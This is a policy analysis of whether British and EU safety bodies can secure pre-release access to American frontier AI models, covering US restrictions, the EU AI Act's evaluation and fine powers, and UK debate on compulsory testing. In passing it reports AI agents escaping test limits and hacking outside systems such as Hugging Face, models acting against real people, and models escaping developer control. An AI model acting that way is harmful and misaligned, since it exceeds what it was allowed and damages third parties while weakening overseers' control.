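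The system card for Mythos 5.2 provides the best evidence that early access resumed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card two days after the launch and listed a section called "UK AISI Testing". The institute almost certainly had the model before release, since its results appeared in the card so soon. It would have had at most 29 days between the reported reversal and the launch, unless Anthropic shared a version earlier.

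That section is in the card's part on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The card covers hacking ability separately. AISI's inclusion therefore shows that Anthropic was again sharing unreleased models, but it does not show that AISI could run the cyber tests most relevant to the September dispute.

By then, Anthropic had also expanded the other ways to get access to its models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through "recently expanded" programmes. Such a programme could give a foreign agency a version with fewer safeguards, but probably only after the model's commercial release.

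AISI clearly had deep access to GPT-6.2 Astra, because it tested the model with its hacking safeguards disabled. But AISI's 1 December report came after the launch and does not show when OpenAI first supplied the model. AISI may have begun testing before release and finished later, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards in June.

Google DeepMind's recent conduct gives some reason to expect that AISI received Gemini 4 early. According to the January parliamentary question, the company gave AISI pre-deployment access to Gemini 3, an improvement on its late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But AISI had listed no evaluation of Gemini 4 by late November, and the government refuses to comment on individual models, so outsiders may not learn about a missed test unless someone leaks it. The Financial Times relied on such a leak to report that Mythos 5.1 had been withheld.

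## Whether a US administration could end access for good

The US government reversed both of its 2026 restrictions within weeks of their becoming public. A later restriction could last longer, and access could also shrink without one. How much access a foreign institute could lose depends partly on the attitude of the administration in office.

### Three attitudes in Washington

If a hostile administration forbade developers to share unreleased models with foreign institutes, even a willing developer would have to refuse. An institute would get only what ordinary customers can buy, or nothing if the ban covered foreign customers too.

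If an administration were indifferent, neither forbidding nor encouraging sharing, developers would share for as long as it suited them. Access would probably decline gradually rather than stop. Developers might send models later or skip some releases, and an institute would have no American official to ask for help.

A US administration that insists on going first still lets foreign safety institutes have access to a model, but only after its own agencies have finished with it. The institutes mainly lose time, though they may not get the model until after its release.

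The Biden administration, which encouraged joint testing, fits none of these descriptions, but access was patchy even then. In May 2024, a House of Commons committee expressed "major concern" that AISI could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported.

The Trump administration was at first close to indifferent to AI safety. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

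Vance was openly hostile to foreign regulation. He said he was troubled by reports of governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that", according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. But voluntary testing is not regulation, and there is no sign that the administration asked developers to stop it in 2025.

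Access that year was roughly what one would expect if the US government were indifferent. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had tested it, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the institute. The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 showed more support by calling for the British and American institutes to cooperate, but the United States suspended it within three months.

By May 2026 the administration wanted to test models itself, which Axios called a sharp change from its earlier opposition to guardrails. The June executive order offered US agencies up to 30 days with a model before "other trusted partners" received it.

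The voluntary framework that followed in August is still unpublished, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of its terms. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. If US agencies receive a nearly finished model and take the full 30 days, an institute that must wait for them to finish has little or no time with the model before launch.

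Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Two days after the October reversal became public, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The June export-control order was hostile in effect, because it barred every foreigner from two models and officials refused to exempt Britain, but there is no sign that the officials who wrote it had AISI in mind. The September request was possessive, because the official who defended it told Stan that partners would get the models once US systems were secure. Since October the administration has been possessive if AISI must still wait its turn, and permissive if it need not.

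One administration can hold several of these attitudes at once. The Commerce Department issued the June order without interagency review, while the September request came from a White House office. A foreign institute that is on good terms with one part of the government may still lose access because of another.

### The argument that access can end

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

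1. Early access needs the developer's consent.
2. The US government can change that consent quickly.
3. The US government has lasting reasons to do so.
4. Therefore foreign institutes can lose early access for good.

The need for consent is hard to dispute. It would disappear only if a foreign law compelled developers to share their models and the foreign government could enforce it, or if the developer had already published the model's weights. The other two premises are easier to dispute.

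### Whether developers could resist

Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. OpenAI changed its plans after only a request, limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was acting "at the request of the US government", according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

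A US official, however, said in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is legally true when the government only makes a request, but OpenAI gave up a planned open launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June order works as an implicit threat to every developer, so the system is voluntary "in name only". That is plausible, although OpenAI has not said it feared an order.

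A developer could go to court. Anthropic is willing to sue the government and has been fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but that label threatened its business directly, and losing AISI's tests would not. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft has promised to sue if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise is meant to reassure paying customers and probably doesn't cover a government institute testing an unreleased model.

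A developer's lawsuit would also be slow. A judge can suspend an order temporarily, but judges are often reluctant to overrule the executive on national security. A lawsuit would be more useful against a permanent ban, because a court could eventually rule that using a model remotely is not an export. A hostile administration would then need a new law or a different legal theory to keep foreign testers out.

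Companies have had more success with lobbying. The executive order sets a 30-day review, reportedly down from 90 days in an earlier version, according to Chatham House. But the companies were protecting their own launches, and they have less reason to lobby for foreign institutes, whose tests bring them no revenue.

Soon after the June order, Louise Marie Hurel argued in a commentary for RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London, that a company the government has just called a supply-chain risk "has little leverage to refuse" it. Being a trusted partner of the US government can also be worth a lot commercially. Because each developer negotiates alone, officials can press them one at a time. Hurel wants the industry to agree on published standards for access, which a company could cite when officials ask for special treatment.

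Developers' staff and offices abroad offer limited protection against a US cutoff. Moving a test to an American company's London office would not have avoided the June order, which covered every destination and the company's foreign employees.

A broad order does disrupt developers that employ foreign staff. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a ban on foreigners using its next model would stop many of the people building the model from working on it. The Commerce Department's partial exemption on 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, which suggests that officials saw the problem. A request to withhold a model from AISI alone would not disrupt the developer's work in this way. The US government can therefore quickly change whether a developer consents to give access, and the developer has less reason to resist a narrow demand than a broad one.

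### Whether Washington's reasons will last

The US has a serious case for testing American models first. A model that can break into well-defended networks can break into American ones, and US agencies are best placed to find out which of those are vulnerable. Every additional organisation with access is another possible source of a leak, and AISI's testing incident in August showed that even a skilled evaluator can lose control of a model. The Bletchley Park statement also gave governments a particular role in testing models developed in their own countries. Britain might well want the same priority in testing a British model.

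This reasoning will become stronger as models get better at hacking. It supports delaying AISI's access until the urgent repairs are finished, not ending it permanently. But each new model may need another round of repairs. Anthropic released new versions of Mythos in June, September and November 2026. With releases this frequent, repeated delays could leave AISI always testing the previous model.

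Keegan McBride, an AI policy director at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, sees a deeper motive. According to The Next Web, he argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Going first would not satisfy an official who saw it this way. Vance's speech in Paris and CAISI's instruction to resist burdensome foreign rules fit this view, but the official who defended the September request gave a narrower reason.

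The United States also has reasons to share models with AISI. AISI finds weaknesses in models that Americans use, and American developers fix them. Evaluators in the United States use AISI's testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is a weak reason to keep giving AISI access, however, because Inspect is open source and Americans could keep using it if the access ended.

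AISI's greater capacity matters more. As long as CAISI remains much smaller, excluding AISI probably means finding fewer flaws in American models before release. But Congress could give CAISI more money, or the White House could rely on the NSA. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that AISI faces growing competition from American non-profits.

Intelligence ties should help Britain in particular. AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies and consults the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. GCHQ has worked closely with the NSA since the 1940s, and the NSA now decides which models count as covered frontier models. American officials therefore have more reason to trust AISI with a dangerous model than to trust most other foreign evaluators. But these ties did not prevent either restriction in 2026, and the NSA could pass its findings to GCHQ without letting AISI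 use the model.

Chatham House argues that restricting foreign institutes does not make the United States readier for a global crisis involving AI, such as a financial crash, because countries would enter the crisis with less shared evidence about the models and less trust in each other. This argument applies to all allies.

Cutting off foreigners also conflicts with the administration's wish to sell American AI abroad. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* points out that the government's AI Action Plan aims to spread American systems worldwide. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the June order showed that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

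Foreign buyers have alternatives to American models. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Chinese, open-weight Qwen models are the most downloaded family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national AI programme is building on them. These alternatives give Washington a strong reason not to repeat the June order, but a much weaker reason to keep giving AISI access, because British companies could still buy an American model that AISI had not tested.

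The speed of the reversals suggests that the administration was not determined to keep foreign testers out. It withdrew the June order after 18 days, and reports of the September request and its reversal were 17 days apart. But the first reversal did not prevent the second restriction, and neither reversal came with a public promise of future access.

The administration has been just as changeable towards Anthropic. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's ban about two months after the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company. Some of Washington's reasons for restricting access are likely to last, but it does not act on them consistently.

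One president could not end access for good through executive power alone. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor could drop the policy. Keeping foreign institutes out for decades would take an act of Congress or the same choice by several administrations.

A long interruption could still end AISI's access for good. AISI attracts recruits partly by offering early access to the best models, and some staff would leave without it. Developers would get used to other testers, and AISI might have less to offer them by the time a friendlier administration took office. On the evidence of 2026, though, AISI is more likely to keep some access and receive models later than it used to.

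### How long analysts expect access to last

McBride is the most pessimistic of the analysts. He called the news that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". Two years from his post is September 2028, when Trump will still be president.

He was writing before the October reversal and before AISI tested Mythos 5.2, both of which are evidence against a steady decline. But his point is also that a government takes a serious risk if its strategy depends on something another government can withdraw in an afternoon. This would be true even if AISI still had full access in 2028.

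Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". The reversal only partly resolves that concern, because American officials have learned that a developer will probably hold back a model when asked and that Britain will respond by lobbying quietly. That makes a second request easier to consider.

The Next Web wrote in September that the case of Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release. The evidence since then is mixed. There is no public evidence that AISI tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September, but it almost certainly had access to Mythos 5.2 before that model launched in November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded later that month that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, which is a more modest claim than McBride's and easier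 to defend.

In July, Chatham House described US policy as volatile and attributed this to competing pressures, including anxiety about China and uncertainty about what the technology can do. If that is right, AISI should expect to lose access at times and then regain it. McBride's view implies that restrictions will become longer and more frequent. The two episodes so far seem to fit Chatham House's description better, but they are too few to rule out a trend. Both also came after Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could hack, so more capable models may bring more restrictions.

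Hurel is concerned with who decides. She uses the term securitisation for treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may take exceptional measures, outside normal debate and oversight. The executive order lets officials use a classified threshold to decide which models are covered. A foreign institute can't see the criteria, so it can't know what would make its access more secure, even when the officials are friendly to it.

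### Whether dependence affects what an institute does

An institute that fears losing access has reasons to avoid offending the developers and the US government, even if nobody threatens it. It could delay an embarrassing result, word it more gently or leave the developer to publish it. It could also concentrate on hacking and biological weapons and neglect risks that American officials care less about. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of AISI's report that Anthropic's models had acted against real people. No evidence connects the two events, but a nervous director might still become more careful.

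The change of "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name in 2025 may be the clearest sign of American influence. The technology secretary's letter to a parliamentary committee about the change is dated 24 February, 13 days after Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (UK Parliament, *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025).

The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, since the British government had its own reasons to be interested in security. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also wrote in a letter about the institute that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing AI. AISI has kept working on risks from models, for example by testing for sabotage in June 2026.

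AISI's publications show no obvious caution about displeasing OpenAI or American officials. In August, less than three months after the Commerce Department showed that it could cut off foreign access overnight, AISI disclosed its testing incident and named the models responsible. On 28 September, while the White House request was still in force as far as outsiders knew, it published its unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, though it could easily have waited.

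Britain's Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic in September, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was preparing to say in an October speech that developers cannot be left to regulate themselves, according to Butcher. The speech was due the day after news that AISI's access had returned.

This evidence has an important gap because outsiders see only what AISI chooses to publish. If AISI had dropped or softened a finding to protect its access, there would probably be no public record of it.

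## The European Union's legal power to evaluate models

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law, the AI Act, that can compel developers to share their models. It allows the European Commission to examine the most capable models and fine developers that refuse. But when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted one of Anthropic's models in 2026, European officials negotiated for months, and by the time ENISA received the model, Anthropic had already released a newer version.

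### What the Commission can demand

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A model can fall into this class by crossing a technical threshold. According to a European Commission question-and-answer document, officials can also designate a model because of its test results, its number of users or the tools it can operate. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission's AI Office checks that they do.

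*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. Article 91 allows the AI Office to demand documents and information, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. Article 93 allows it to require a developer to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the EU market.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access must state its legal basis, reasons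 and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific and says the Commission may ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical or other constraints that seriously impede the evaluation. On paper, this goes further than the access AISI had in June, which did not include weights.

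The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This stops the developer from learning which tests to prepare for. But it might worry the developer, because its logs could be the first sign that a test had gone wrong.

The Commission may have outside experts do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the Commission may not have many to choose from.

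Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing information or giving misleading answers. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but that figure is not in the official text. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

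### The Code of Practice on outside testing

Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta has not signed. A company that does not sign must comply in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the code's terms on outside testing. Signatories must test their models themselves and also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them. They must send the AI Office their own report on the model, along with any available reports from those evaluators.

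These terms do not give the AI Office a chance to test the model itself. The action plan acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and the Commission still has to propose criteria for which organisations qualify. A developer could probably use AISI or an American firm for the testing.

The AI Office might therefore learn what AISI found without testing anything itself, if AISI gives the developer a written report and the report counts as an external evaluation. But the EU would then depend on AISI's access. If the White House again asked developers to withhold models from Britain, the AI Office could also lose this source of information.

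### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers of the most advanced models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, did not change the enforcement date. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the AI Act, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The detailed regulation on access entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

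The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the requests covered security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office has sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, both companies had disclosed that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office made the requests after finding the documents that the companies provided voluntarily insufficient. If their answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation under Article 92.

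It does not appear to have taken that step with any developer, and there is no public record of a demand for access to a model or of a fine. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, but no alert from the panel is public.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforceable" would be more accurate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

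The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### A model already on the EU market

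The law is clearest for a model that European customers can already buy, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the AI Office suspects that the model poses a systemic risk, it can demand access under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. It does not need to wait for an alert from the scientific panel, because an alert is only one of the possible reasons to investigate. The developer must provide access by the deadline or risk a fine.

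The Commission and the developer could still disagree about how much access the evaluation needs. The regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could object that a test of its safeguards does not require the weights. The developer could also ask for more time or challenge the independence of the Commission's experts.

An evaluation at this stage could lead to better safeguards or a withdrawal. But it would not be pre-deployment access.

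### A model about to be released in the EU

The main legal dispute is whether the AI Office can demand access to a finished model before the developer starts selling it in Europe.

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in July that advanced models must be evaluated before they enter the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*).

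Some of the rules support this position. A developer must tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, which would be odd if the Act had no force until launch. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take urgent interim measures to stop a model from reaching the market. However, the Commission must find preliminary evidence of an infringement before it takes such measures, and a regulation that sets out procedures under the Act cannot extend the Act's scope.

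The opposing argument relies on an exemption that, according to MLex (2026), covers "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that technology companies dispute that the rules apply at all before launch. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when something enters the market.

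The two positions are partly compatible. A developer might have to assess risks throughout training, while the AI Office could check this only after launch, by demanding the earlier records and fining a developer that had skipped the assessments. Developers would then have a reason to test carefully before release, but the AI Office would have no right to take part in that testing.

Even if the Commission is right, four weeks may be too short. The AI Office would have to learn that the model was ready, consult the Board, write a reasoned request and give the developer time to comply. A willing developer can give AISI access without any of these steps.

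### A model never offered in the EU

The Commission's legal case for evaluating a model is weakest when the developer uses it only internally or sells it only outside Europe. In the spring, The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised an argument by the commentator Farrell that the AI Office had a legal basis to seek some oversight of Mythos. That argument applied only if Anthropic planned to offer the model in the EU.

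A limited release makes it harder to determine whether a model has been placed on the EU market. If Anthropic gives Mythos to a few European companies so that they can repair their software, lawyers could argue over whether that counts. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions of the AI companies' models were available in the EU.

The Commission might also be able to evaluate Mythos 5 through Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, and which Anthropic restored to customers worldwide in July. If the AI Office demanded employee-level access to Fable 5, it could perhaps turn off those safeguards and measure the hacking ability that Mythos 5 offers to approved partners. The same reasoning would apply to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The Commission has not publicly tried this, and Anthropic might reply that the Act covers only the version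 it sells in Europe.

The summer's hacking incidents raise the question of what the AI Office can do about a model that harms European organisations before anyone in Europe can buy it. Soares found it unclear how the office's powers apply when an unreleased model affects a real system during a test. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the power to obtain access and run independent evaluations. But when he spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models, he meant those already on the EU market.

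### If US law forbids what EU law demands

Suppose the US Commerce Department repeats its June export-control order for a new model, and the Commission demands access to that model under Article 92. Under a broad reading of export law, the developer would need a US licence because the Commission is a foreign body. Without one, the developer would risk criminal penalties in the United States for granting access and a large fine in Europe for refusing.

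Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation has an exception for a developer whose own government forbids it to comply. The Commission would have some discretion, because Article 101 allows fines but does not require them. It could also extend the deadline while the developer applied for a licence. The developer might argue that it was not at fault because it had no lawful choice, though it would still have refused deliberately. No court appears to have ruled on such a conflict under the AI Act.

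The developer would probably obey the US government first. Anthropic shut down two models within a day of the June order, while a company facing an EU fine has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission's strongest sanction, removing the model from the European market, would also achieve little if the American order had already cut off European customers.

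A narrower American restriction might let a developer sell a model in Europe but forbid it to send the weights abroad. This would create a more difficult conflict. The Commission could avoid it by testing the model remotely, if American law did not treat remote use as an export. It might also appoint an American expert to run tests in the United States, although sending dangerous results to Brussels could raise the same export questions.

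An informal request, like the one the White House made about AISI in September, would not make compliance with EU law illegal. A developer that received a valid demand under Article 92 would therefore have a legal duty to comply and only political pressure not to. This gives the EU an advantage over Britain, whose memoranda create no such duty, but the advantage would end if US officials turned their request into an order.

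The Commission is preparing for a loss of access rather than relying on the law to prevent it. In its action plan, it promises a "European Blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The blueprint should include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government cuts off access, but it will create no new duties for developers.

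### How ENISA gained access to Mythos 5

European governments had worried about access since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* describes growing pressure on the Commission from member states and other EU institutions. Stan reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to Mythos and other models.

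The Commission could not compel anyone to provide access that spring because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. After weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, according to Chatham House. The EU lost it days later because of the American export-control order.

Bertuzzi wrote on 7 July that ENISA and other European authorities had gained restricted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. This report may refer to the June offer or to the older Mythos Preview, because the Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised this access three months earlier.

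The export-control order explains only part of the delay. It lasted 18 days, and ENISA got access more than ten weeks after it ended. Anthropic was coordinating with the US government over its international partners during that time, but neither Anthropic nor the government has explained why ENISA had to wait so long.

As far as the public evidence shows, ENISA gained access to Mythos through negotiation. Anthropic offered access before the Commission could enforce the Act. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" when he announced the result, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Article 92 also gives its powers to the Commission and the AI Office, not to ENISA, which was interested in finding software flaws.

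The new powers may still have helped ENISA get access to Mythos 5, which it received less than six weeks after they took effect. Anthropic had reason to stay on good terms with a regulator that could now investigate it. But ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to American organisations on 1 September. By early December there was no public sign that it had received that version or its successor, Mythos 5.2.

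Legal power can also make voluntary access harder to get. Bertuzzi reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had preferred to work with AISI because it is not a regulator. AISI helps developers repair the embarrassing weaknesses they show it, but showing the same weaknesses to the AI Office may give it evidence for a fine.

### Testing before release by European bodies

There appears to be no public record of the AI Office testing an American frontier model before its release. Its technical discussions with developers gave it information about models, which is not the same as access to them.

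ENISA may have come closest. Regnier said on 10 September that it had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing to the public a week earlier. He did not say whether ENISA had the model before then.

France has its own safety institute, but there is no public evidence that it has tested an American model before release either. No government body in the EU received Mythos Preview for safety testing in April. A national institute has no power of its own under Article 92. It could take part in a compulsory evaluation only if the Commission appointed it or its staff as independent experts.

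The Commission wants to build more testing capacity within the EU, drawing on expertise in the member states, and aims to have it running in 2027. The new evaluators would test models for developers that need outside evaluations under the Code of Practice, though developers could choose other evaluators.

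## British proposals for compulsory testing

Britain has no law like the EU's AI Act. AISI cannot make a developer share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. AISI's website still lists it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was working from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

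Labour politicians have talked since 2024 about binding rules, which could include compulsory access, meaning access that a developer must grant or face a legal penalty. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, publicly opposed compulsory access.

### Promises of a law since 2024

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not list an AI bill. In November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

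The government did not introduce a bill for compulsory testing in 2025. Trump had returned to office that January, Britain was negotiating with Washington over trade, and the law would have applied mainly to American companies. In March, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill, which would have created an AI authority and required companies to open their systems to accredited auditors. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

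Andy Burnham took office in the week of 23 July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities with rising geopolitical tensions. The testing law is an example, because compulsory testing that reassures British voters could annoy the US government, which controls access to the models.

### The debate of autumn 2026

The debate revived because of an accident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked how confident ministers were in the developers' own testing before release. Onwurah asked for a reply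 by 18 September and said she would publish it, but none appears to be public.

Days later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about this in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

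Narayan (2026) did answer another committee chair, Liam Byrne of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in a letter of 23 September. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. Ministers usually write to colleagues when they want agreement on a new policy, so the lack of a letter suggests that no bill was imminent.

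Narayan was blunter at Labour's conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids training a model.

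Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not help AISI, which needs access to models that companies train in America and sell in Britain. Breese gives the example of Getty Images, which sued Stability AI but dropped its claim over the training of an image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

On 12 October, the day after news of the White House's reversal, Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports building up AISI's expertise, but AISI has no legal right to access models comparable to the inspectors' right to enter mills.

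MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, AISI and senior officials the next day. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said the officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. The committee planned to compare what it heard about safety testing and incident reporting with the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers the defences of essential services.

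*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, makes the clearest call for compulsory access. The committee, which includes MPs from three parties, listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models. It separately listed the lack of powers to halt a release, independent checks on safety claims, and controls on how developers use models internally. The committee can recommend a law but cannot introduce one for the government.

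Two weeks later, on 29 November, AISI's directors warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. In the first, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. In the second, they wrote that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain. Neither passage mentions legislation or access to models.

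Burnham gave the committee four principles, according to the transcript published that day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Humans must be able to control AI at every level, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve good ends. He suggested that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", which would be closer access than AISI has now. That evening the government published his two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

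Burnham told the MPs that his principles should start a conversation about "global guardrails", and that Britain would lead it during its G20 presidency in 2027. He did not promise a British law in the exchange. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

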